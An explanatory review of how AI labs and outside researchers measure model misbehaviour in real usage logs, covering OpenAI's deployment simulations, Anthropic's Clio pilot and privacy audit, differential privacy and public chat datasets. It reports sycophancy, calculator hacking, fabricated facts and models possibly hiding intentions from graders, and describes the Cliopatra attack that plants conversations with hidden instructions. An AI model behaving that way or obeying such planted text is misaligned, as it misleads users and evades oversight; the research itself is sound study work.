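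The simulation for GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In 700,000 conversations, that means about 246 cases instead of about 12. Compared with GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, the forecast suggested that the problem was nearly solved, but the rate had tripled. By then OpenAI knew about the behaviour and had written a grader for it.

Williams and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by comparing GPT-5.4's replay of its own traffic with its replies to older GPT-5.2 conversations. The comparison showed how much a change in what users asked would affect the errors. For the largest errors, this change mattered less than the mismatch between the simulated environment and the real one. The researchers estimate that without that mismatch, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

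The researchers suspect that the main fault was in the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software ChatGPT uses. They say they have since fixed this. Their explanation seems plausible because calculator hacking depends on a tool, but they report no new forecast for it, so it is unclear how much the fix helps.

### How rare a fault the audit could find

Before looking at GPT-5.4's live results, the researchers also predicted that its traffic would contain no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate. They assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. They allowed a 5% chance that at least one of these would appear fewer than ten times by bad luck, or 0.5% for each.

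With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A fault at that rate should appear 20 times on average, so fewer than ten appearances would be very unlikely. Under the 3/*p* rule, which requires only one case, the threshold would be about 1 in 233,000.

The audit found no new misalignment in GPT-5.4. How reassuring this is depends on whether the software detects everything that occurs ten times in the sample, and the only evidence for this is its success with calculator hacking. Even if it does, a fault that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations would appear only about seven times, so the audit could miss it.

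Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rarer faults by sampling more heavily from conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimates for the skewed sample. This could greatly reduce the computing needed, but it requires guessing which conversations are risky, and few people would have expected misbehaviour in conversations involving simple arithmetic.

### Simulating coding agents

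OpenAI has also tried the method on its coding agent, Codex. If an unreleased agent repeated a task on live systems, it could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had the tools imitated by a second model, which could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

They then showed another model the real ending of a session beside a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of the material, it was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so the result may be somewhat worse on new kinds of task.

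The test used roughly 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI has since used a similar simulation for a major release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, across more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's engineers presumably use coding agents differently from a hospital or a small business, so these results are only limited evidence about business use.

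### Searching for conversations that go wrong

Deployment simulation starts from a random sample, which is inefficient if most conversations are harmless. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, narrows the search to conversations in which the user becomes upset, discouraged or annoyed. A reasoning model, which Sheahan calls an AI judge, looks for signs of this change, checks whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain it, and quotes the evidence. Software then groups the diagnoses to find common problems.

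One user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, named a different earthquake and repeated its answer when the user questioned it. Another user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro (a small program inside a spreadsheet) to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user discovered the mistake only after running it. Someone reading only the first reply might have missed the problem, which became clear in the user's next message.

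Sheahan found that conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This makes worsening mood a useful but weak clue. As a hypothetical example, 5% of conversations might show worsening mood, with violations in 2% of these and 1% of the rest. A search for worsening mood would then miss about nine-tenths of all violations, and 98% of the conversations it selected would contain none. Sheahan gives no underlying rates, so the real figures could be better or worse.

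The method also depends partly on luck. In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging someone for a gift card, apparently as part of a romance scam. The search flagged the conversation because the message described distress, which the AI judge labelled as a possible sign that the user was upset.

Sheahan checked the judges' findings for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 against differences that people already knew about. The judges found, for example, that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o, as many users had complained. In a separate test with human ratings, newer judges were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. Both checks are encouraging for problems that people can recognise, but they are weaker evidence about faults that users rarely notice, such as calculator hacking.

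### Harmful conversations that users like

A mood-based search would have particular trouble finding harmful replies that please the user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied such replies in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values.

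Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe", and Anthropic's Clio tool summarised the patterns. In one severe pattern, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In another, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word before returning for the next one.

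Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

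These figures describe the risk of harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may not come back to say so.

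The rates also depend on how the grader separates moderate cases from severe ones. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a confusion between "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations. If the grader had wrongly rated as severe a number of moderate cases equal to a tenth of these, they would make up more than half of the reported severe cases. Even with such an error, severe cases would still be uncommon but not extremely rare, though an exact rate like 0.076% might be wrong.

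Among chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell when users appeared to have acted on Claude's judgements or scripts, but according to Anthropic, people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. A company could not reliably find these conversations by looking for complaints or a worsening mood.

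Retention rules also limited the study. The researchers wanted to see whether the problem had grown between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic no longer had a full record of ordinary chats. They had to rely on chats with user feedback, in which moderate and severe cases had become more common, especially after May 2025. They could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started giving feedback. A modest random sample of chats from each month would at least have ruled out the last explanation.

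Anthropic has also used old conversations to test new models. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automated grader found sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise, in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal advice. The figure was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Users had shared some older conversations through the feedback button, and Anthropic had new models continue those in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Unlike OpenAI's random sample, this one contains only known failures, so it can show whether a fault has improved but not how often it will occur in ordinary use.

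### What outsiders can check

The companies have wide access to their own logs, but they do not study everything. For its main forecasts, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, and use through the API or Codex. So a model could have often misread contracts that lawyers uploaded without affecting the published rates. Anthropic's study of disempowerment covers one week of consumer use in December.

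Both companies also use their own models as graders. Claude Opus 4.5 rated conversations that mostly involved another Claude model, and GPT-5 graded its successors. A grader may share the blind spots of the model it judges, especially on tone or flattery. Grading can go wrong even when the rules are clear. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's poor score on hateful content and found that it came from requests to translate such text, which its policies allow. The company had good reason to investigate a mistake that made its model look worse than it was, but a mistake in the model's favor might not get the same attention.

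OpenAI's graders also rely on the models' hidden reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to conceal their intentions. The measured rate of deception could then fall without the models becoming more honest.

Outsiders can check some of the work, but they cannot count the original cases again. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions publicly, so readers can see which ones failed. Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions, which other researchers can apply to their own sets of conversations. OpenAI has also tested whether outsiders could run deployment simulation with WildChat instead of the company's private logs.

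OpenAI registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, but the correct figure was 267.7. The error made the simulation look better against the no-change forecast. Williams and colleagues found it themselves and published the less favourable result, along with the failed forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model used a browser as a calculator. They deserve credit for this, but the disclosure was voluntary. If a future audit finds something more damaging, the company will again decide how much to publish, except where the law requires disclosure.

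## Outside researchers asking questions of logs they cannot read

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups ask their own questions about Claude's conversation logs without reading any of the conversations. The groups used Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio, and depended on Claude's reading of every conversation. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outsiders.

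### How the tool answers a question

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) and Tamkin and colleagues describe a process with six steps:

1. A researcher writes a question, such as whether Claude disagrees with the user at any point. The question can have fixed answers, ask for a number or leave the answer open.
2. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers the question, under instructions to leave out private details. Ordinary software handles simple questions, such as how many messages the user sent.
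3. Software tallies the fixed and numerical answers. It turns each open answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers into clusters.
4. The tool merges or drops clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts.
5. Claude reads some of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details.
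6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that reveals private information. In the 2026 project, Anthropic's staff also reviewed every open-ended cluster by hand.

The researcher receives the descriptions, the counts, and tables showing how the answers to different questions overlap. Anthropic's staff do not see the conversations either when they use the tool for research. Computing for 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 in 2024, but Anthropic still found the project slow and resource-intensive, largely because of the reviews around each run.

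Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool in 2024 on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. It placed 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. When the researchers checked results by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description.

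These accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics. Anthropic warns that the 2024 work did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, and that the figures "should not be cited in support of those clusters". Readers can usually tell whether a conversation is about a tax return, but two careful readers could easily disagree about whether Claude gave in too quickly when a user objected.

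### The pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR

Anthropic chose groups it already knew: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Work began in February 2026. Each group proposed its questions, and Anthropic's staff helped phrase them so the tool could run them. After a trial and a legal and privacy review, each group received one full run on its own random sample from April and May.

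| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people work with Claude | How people feel while using Claude | Time saved by coding agents |
| Sample | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations |
| Open-ended clusters edited or removed | 1.9% | 3.33%, plus all the results of one question | 1.8% |
| Share of conversations in those clusters | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |
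| Full write-up in early December 2026 | Published in November | Unfinished | Unfinished |

All the samples came from consumer accounts. METR's sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It came from dates before and after a model release, so METR could compare the two periods.

The groups had about 60 days to analyse their results and send Anthropic a first write-up. By contract, the company could review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company asked for some corrections to how the groups described the tool.

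Anthropic had broader redaction rights in a separate project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, where Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR reports that it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In the pilot, Anthropic published the same outputs it gave its partners, so anyone can redo the analysis, but only with the clusters as given.

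According to Anthropic, it shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users got around Claude's safeguards. It told the groups which clusters it had changed and why. There are good reasons to withhold working instructions, but each successful workaround is also an instance of Claude failing to behave as intended. The published data therefore leave out some of the failures that safety researchers would most like to study.

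The trial runs were a limited safeguard. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but its partners could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat, whose conversations they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories in the real run.

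Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because they were so flawed, and it strongly suspects that the question's wording caused the problem. Staff noticed the problem while reviewing the cluster descriptions. They would have been less likely to notice it if the descriptions had been plausible but false.

### What the three groups found

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports Stanford's results, which cover 17 questions and 891 clusters. People led the work in 72% of conversations, with Claude assisting. The researchers found friction, meaning something that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. The model alone caused 38.6% of these cases and the user alone caused 19.4%. In the other 42.0%, a vague request and the model's misreading of it made each other worse.

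Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction. When they challenged the model's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning 81.5% of the time. Rewording the request worked less well.

Some of the headline figures cover fewer conversations than they seem to. In its summary, Anthropic says that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. Shao and colleagues found this in 56% of the conversations that contained a task to assess. About a third of all conversations contained no such task, so the overall share is closer to 37%. Similarly, Claude taught the user something in 67% of the conversations assessed for learning, or about 47% of the whole sample.

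Comparing results between companies is harder still. Shao and colleagues attribute 8.3% of conversations with friction to hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. This is about 4% of all conversations. OpenAI's grader found fabricated facts in about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies. These figures don't show that Claude invents facts 13 times as often, because one study counts conversations and the other counts single replies, and their definitions differ. To compare the companies, someone would have to read a sample from each and apply the same definition to both.

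The Stanford team checked each question on ten WildChat conversations before the run. Claude's answers initially matched the researchers' labels 56% of the time, and the team rewrote the instructions until every answer matched. A perfect score on ten fresh conversations would still be compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and this score is weaker evidence because the team had adjusted the instructions to fit the ten it tested. An error rate of even a few per cent might be tolerable for friction, which appears in half of all conversations, but for a behaviour that appears in 1 in 10,000, the errors would far outnumber the real cases.

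The researchers also measured how widely Claude's answers varied across 10,000 WildChat conversations. This helped them notice that Claude might be choosing the middle of a five-point scale by default, so they added a sixth point. The test could show whether a question separated conversations into different groups, but not whether Claude had put them in the right ones.

Oxford has released only early results. According to Anthropic, users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, to push back where it refused or disagreed, and to be more intellectually engaged where it was eccentric. These patterns do not show whether Claude influenced the user's mood or responded to it. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation, so its overall impression may have affected both judgments and made the link between them look stronger.

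METR's early results suggest that newer Claude models save programmers more time than older ones. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared this with the time the work actually took. METR also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This only partly supports the estimates, because if Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect but the apparent speed-up would be twice the real one.

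METR's earlier *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had a similar weakness. It used transcripts from seven staff members and checked the model's estimates against only 34 known times. METR warns that the method probably overstates the time saved, partly because staff tend to do tasks in which they specialise and would have been faster than the average engineer even without an agent.

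### The privacy audit

Before releasing the results, Anthropic wrote a threat model, a description of the attacks that the published data should withstand. It draws on draft European guidance on anonymity and on the UK regulator's idea of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public source to identify someone. Anthropic counts four outcomes as harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude
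- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small, identifiable group
- exposing an identifiable organisation's private activities

An attacker can compromise privacy without narrowing the data down to one person. Anthropic considers it much worse to identify 20 people who might be seeking advice on ending a relationship than 20 people who might like swimming.

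Not every leak counts as a harm under the threat model. If the tool reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, but suppresses the high-frustration category, a reader can work out that the remaining conversation belongs there. Someone studying rare behaviour can use this small gap in the group-size rule to learn that a single case exists, but not what happened in it.

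Anthropic gave the threat model and the results to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which had two weeks to try to identify users. The auditors received $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more. They did not identify anyone or find any violation of the threat model. They recognised a popular open-source software project from details in one cluster description, but could not link its use to any person or organisation.

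Anthropic plans to respond mainly by substantially raising the minimum number of users in a cluster. This would make software projects harder to recognise, but it would also hide more behaviour. For example, if the minimum rose from 50 to 500 in a sample of 250,000 conversations, a behaviour would usually have to occur in about 1 in 500 conversations to appear, rather than 1 in 5,000.

The audit is useful evidence about what an attacker could learn from reading these three sets of results after publication. The studies were already complete when the auditors started, so they could not test what an attacker might learn by planting conversations beforehand. Their failure to identify anyone in two weeks also does not prove that identification is impossible.

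### Planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues studied the possibility that the audit left out. In their attack, called Cliopatra, an attacker who already knows a few facts about a person plants conversations that resemble that person's and contain hidden instructions for the models that process them. If the tool groups the planted conversations with the real one, the cluster can meet the minimum size even though it contains only one real conversation. The cluster's description may then reveal the person's private details.

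The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's system. They mixed synthetic medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat and assumed the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the tool, the attacker correctly named the target's disease in 39% of cases. An AI model that guessed from the same facts, without the tool's output, was right in 22% of cases.

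The danger is greater than the gap between 39% and 22% implies, because the attacker can often tell when the answer is right. In another version of the test, the attacker answered only when a suspicious cluster named a disease. With Claude models, the attacker answered for 17% of targets and was right every time. With Qwen models, it answered for 65% of targets and was right for 98.4% of those.

Larger samples offered more protection. In tests where the attacker knew five symptoms, again using Claude models, the attacker could give an answer for 26% of targets with 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. However, every answer the attacker gave at 100,000 was still correct. The pilot's samples were larger than any of these, so the share of targets might be lower still.

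When the researchers ran the tool's automated privacy check on 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, it flagged none of them. It gave more than half the top privacy score, on the grounds that age, gender and symptoms are general information. Human reviewers might have caught the cruder descriptions, but Annamalai and colleagues also designed a version of the attack whose descriptions look harmless.

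Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical. Outsiders would not know what the researchers were asking or when to plant conversations, since Anthropic publishes a study's dates only afterwards. The planted conversations would also have to enter a random sample, form a large enough cluster and pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a dishonest research partner, or someone close to one, could know the study's design. They add that malicious users reportedly already run very large numbers of conversations with Claude.

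Random sampling probably protects people more than secrecy about the dates. Suppose a study samples 1 in 1,000 conversations. An attacker can plant a thousand times as many conversations to get enough of them into the sample, but cannot make the target's own conversation any more likely to be included. An attack on a single conversation would therefore fail at least 99.9% of the time. The protection is weaker if the target has many similar conversations or the attacker tries many targets.

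Sampling would also protect people less in a study of rare behaviour. Such a study needs a very large sample or a narrow selection, such as every conversation flagged by a safety classifier, either of which makes a particular person's conversation more likely to be included. A study of what people use Claude for could plausibly be safer than a search for one unusual fault.

In *Research highlight*, privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines describes Cliopatra as a clever new version of an attack that experts have known about for decades. Desfontaines faults Anthropic for presenting Clio's design as inherently private without rigorously analysing possible attackers, but also suggests that Clio may not need stronger mathematical protection in practice, partly because Anthropic samples the conversations and was not sharing the data publicly. The second reason does not apply to the pilot, whose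 results anyone can download.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google use models to remove private details and sort conversations into categories. Annamalai and colleagues argue that these other companies' systems have similar weaknesses, though they have not tested the attack on them. They say they chose Clio because Anthropic had documented it well enough for others to rebuild it, so Anthropic was exposed to criticism partly because it was more open.

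### What differential privacy would change

Differential privacy replaces the judgement that an attack is impractical with a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of logs that are identical except for one conversation, and let *M* be the system that analyses them. The system is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

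Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. When ε is close to zero, exp(ε) is close to 1, and the system is almost equally likely to produce any given result with or without the conversation. The second number, δ, allows a small chance of exceeding that limit. The guarantee holds however much the attacker already knows, even if the attacker wrote every other conversation in the logs.

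Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy because it is difficult to apply to written descriptions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that does apply it to them. A model first extracts keywords from each conversation, and an algorithm sorts the conversations into clusters, adding random noise in the process. The system then counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and selects the most common words. It writes the cluster's description from those general words, so a detail from one conversation is unlikely to appear in it.

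Google has since used Urania to study real prompts about creating and editing images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) stresses that Urania does not rely on a model to remove every private detail. Clio's first layer relies on a model for this, and in Cliopatra's tests it often left in a person's age, gender or disease.

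The formula also shows how thoroughly the guarantee hides something that happened to only one user. Suppose a model does something strange in a single conversation, and let *q* be the chance that the system would report this behaviour if that conversation were missing. Any such report would be a false alarm, so a useful system keeps *q* low, say at 0.1%. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.001%, the chance that the system reports the real case is at most

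2.72 × 0.1% + 0.001% ≈ 0.27%.

The system would miss the behaviour at least 99.7% of the time. A better algorithm would not help, because this limit follows from the guarantee itself. The highest possible chance of reporting the behaviour rises quickly as more conversations show it, to about 2% for three conversations and 15% for five. From seven onwards, the guarantee alone no longer prevents a reliable report, though a real system may need many more cases.

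But differential privacy can allow an accurate estimate of even a very low rate, provided someone has already defined the fault, the logs are numerous enough and the grader makes few mistakes. If a behaviour occurs in one in a million conversations, a company with 100 million logs should have about 100 examples, and a standard differentially private count with ε = 1 would usually be within 3 of the correct number. Differential privacy is a much greater obstacle to finding a fault that nobody has described.

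Practical systems often weaken the guarantee to get useful results. Annamalai and colleagues tested Cliopatra on a version of Urania with ε set to 25 and 50. At 25, exp(ε) is about 72 billion, so the guarantee puts almost no meaningful limit on what one conversation can reveal. The noise still reduced the share of the attacker's answers that were correct, from 100% against Clio to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models. At 50, the share was between 58% and 100%. Annamalai and colleagues consider both settings too weak for real use.

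Even weak privacy settings make the results less useful. Annamalai and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found Urania covered noticeably fewer topics than a system without the privacy guarantee. Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each person, so someone who has discussed the same illness in fifty conversations gets less protection than someone who mentioned it in one.

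*SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer differentially private system, also points out that earlier methods mostly examine one attribute at a time and publish separate counts for each. A researcher could learn how often a fault occurred and how many conversations involved spreadsheets, but not how often the fault occurred in conversations involving spreadsheets. Finding the cause of a fault usually requires the combined figure.

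### Judging rare behaviour without the text

Besides privacy rules, researchers face the risk that Claude will report behaviour that did not occur. Anthropic advised its partners that Claude will answer almost any question about a conversation, even when nothing in the text supports an answer. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running, and might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting still.

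Questions about faults are especially prone to this error. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic recommends offering "nothing notable" as an answer, or first using a separate classifier to select conversations that may contain a problem. Either would help with common faults, but the classifier's false alarms would still be a problem for rare ones.

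The cluster descriptions can make a minor problem sound serious. Anthropic instructs Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem anyway. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy". This bias makes sense for a safety team that will read the suspicious conversations and discard the false alarms. An outside researcher cannot read them and may mistake the label for a finding.

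The size of a cluster is also unreliable. Two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters, and Claude may split one behaviour across several clusters by describing it in different ways. Small clusters can combine unrelated behaviours. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed-answer questions to measure how common a behaviour is, and open-ended clusters only to understand what it involves. However, researchers cannot write a fixed-answer question about a fault that nobody has described yet.

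Outside researchers also cannot easily follow up on a surprising result. Each study draws a new sample, which Anthropic treats as a privacy protection because it prevents anyone from combining several studies' answers about the same conversations. If a description suggests a strange new behaviour, the researchers cannot ask a better question about the conversations it came from. They would have to request another run, and the behaviour might be too rare to appear in the new sample.

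A limited amount of reading would solve much of this. Suppose a question flags 250 conversations, and an authorised reviewer reads a random 50 and finds that only one was flagged correctly. The researchers could then estimate that about 2% of the flagged conversations are real cases, without seeing any of the text. Anthropic allows such reading for safety work, but it promised that nobody would read conversations for research, so the pilot could not include even this check.

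## Public and donated collections of conversations

Researchers who want to read conversations in full can use collections made outside AI companies. Some teams have offered free chatbots in exchange for the logs, while others have paid people for their chat histories or gathered conversations that users shared online. These collections contain millions of conversations, but each method favours certain kinds of user, and the largest collections mostly contain conversations with older models. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which pools seven of these datasets so that people can check company reports against an independent source.

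### Free chatbots and comparison sites

*WildChat* collected conversations from two free chatbots that its researchers put online in April 2023, one running GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept an agreement and then confirm in a second window that their data "may be published or shared". The agreement allowed the researchers to use the data for research and product development, and to keep it for as long as necessary. By May 2024, *WildChat* had 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. The researchers suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budget reasons.

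A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and contains about 4.7 million conversations. Its data is less clean than the first release's. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports very large spikes in the daily numbers of conversations and IP addresses late in the period, and advises caution about results that depend on linking conversations from the same user.

WildChat's users were unusual. The chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a site for people who build and share AI models, and links to them circulated on Reddit. Anonymity probably attracted people who wanted to hide what they were doing, and at least one of two automated filters flagged over 10% of user messages as toxic. Copied prompts also distort the data. Just 211 users pasted in the same prompt for sexually explicit stories a total of 3,903 times, so a fault that only this prompt triggers could appear in up to 1 in 270 WildChat conversations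 and almost nowhere else.

Model-comparison sites also offer free access, but their visitors come partly to test the models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. The conversations came from a site where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side. Visitors agreed to the release of their conversations by accepting the terms of use. The team tried to remove conversations containing personal details but kept unsafe ones for safety research.

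The million conversations are split among 25 models, so the sample for any one model can be small. Nearly half involved one version of Vicuna, an open model that the site offered by default, while 7,304 involved GPT-4 and 2,241 involved Claude 2. A behaviour that occurred in 1 in 100,000 of GPT-4's conversations would probably not appear at all.

The site's later operator, LMArena (2025), released 140,000 more conversations from April to July 2025. Each record contains two models' replies and the user's vote between them. If the user continues after voting, the site picks two new models and shows both of them the winning reply. A strange answer late in a session may be a reaction to what another model wrote. For example, Gemini models did worse in later rounds, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline from the first round to the second was much smaller when the earlier reply also came from a Gemini model.

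The site's terms also affect what people can discuss. Under LMArena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2025), dated shortly after that collection period, users grant the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to their conversations and accept that they have no expectation of privacy. They must not enter sensitive personal information, such as medical or financial details. Users who follow this rule cannot ask about their own illness or debts, where a model's mistakes could do serious harm.

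### People who hand over their own histories

Other projects collect conversations from the products people already use. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) presents a browser add-on that records chats on ChatGPT and several sites for open models. A banner shows when it is recording, and a button pauses it. The add-on keeps each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours so the user can delete it before it reaches the researchers' server. It then sends the text with the time, the web address and a random user ID.

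The delay gives people more control than a pop-up window, because they can decide after seeing what they wrote. It also lets them remove conversations that embarrassed them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the add-on's main problem so far is a lack of users. Their wider collection contains over 2.3 million conversations but consists mostly of other people's datasets, including WildChat. ShareGPT, an earlier add-on, collected over 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, and about 90,000 of them became a public dataset before the service closed.

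More people share their conversations when they are paid. Measure Protocol, which pays people for data about their behaviour, runs a panel of US users who chose to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 of these users, dating from July to October 2025. The researchers divided long histories by topic into about 395,000 shorter conversations. They received de-identified text, which only authorised team members could read.

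In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site that finds paid participants for studies, and showed them how to request and upload their data. Each participant received $5 for their conversations and $2 for a survey, with small extra payments for optional files. Nearly half lived in the United States, so the method does not depend entirely on European law. The dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, with the time and model for each message. The team did not collect the file containing names and contact details.

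Smaller collections cover uses that the large ones miss. *EduWild* (2026) contains 1,726 conversations with chatbots configured by teachers, and everyone involved gave informed consent. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. The researchers could use only 145 of them after removing short conversations and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. The transcripts also lack the settings users gave their companions, so a researcher cannot tell whether an odd reply came from the model or from a persona the user had designed.

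### Whether sharing a link is consent

Most chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, for addresses that matched the pattern of these links. They opened each page in an automated browser and saved the text, collecting 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Anyone, including journalists, could do the same without asking the companies or the users.

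A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, contained 244,484 conversations from nine platforms in September 2026. About 31% of its links came from ShareChat's list. Its maintainers update it every week and say that public collections usually lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months. They also include harmful replies, which they say public collections often leave out.

Yan and colleagues argue that voluntary sharing is a sufficient basis for research. Users created the links themselves, and the team did not bypass logins or collect from private accounts. A university ethics board approved the work. The researchers used software to remove personal details, and their licence forbids attempts to identify users. They call other collections a kind of "forced" sharing, because people who know that researchers are recording them may behave differently.

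This is a reasonable defence of using the links, but a poor argument that users consented. Someone who sends a link to colleagues has agreed that those colleagues can read the conversation. They may realise that a stranger could read it too, but they have not agreed to its inclusion in a permanent research dataset. Sharing a link therefore does not meet the European standard described earlier, which requires consent to be specific and informed. The ethics board's approval shows that the university found the risks acceptable, not that users agreed. Researchers may be able to justify studying shared links as they would study public posts, but they should not describe the conversations as donated.

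The claim about natural behaviour is also weaker than it looks. Using the same OpenAI filter, Yan and colleagues flagged 2.9% of ShareChat's user messages as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. WildChat's users knew their words might be published and still wrote more of what people usually hide, perhaps because they were anonymous. ShareChat's users did not expect researchers to read their chats, but they chose which to share after seeing how they turned out. Yan and colleagues accept that this biases the sample.

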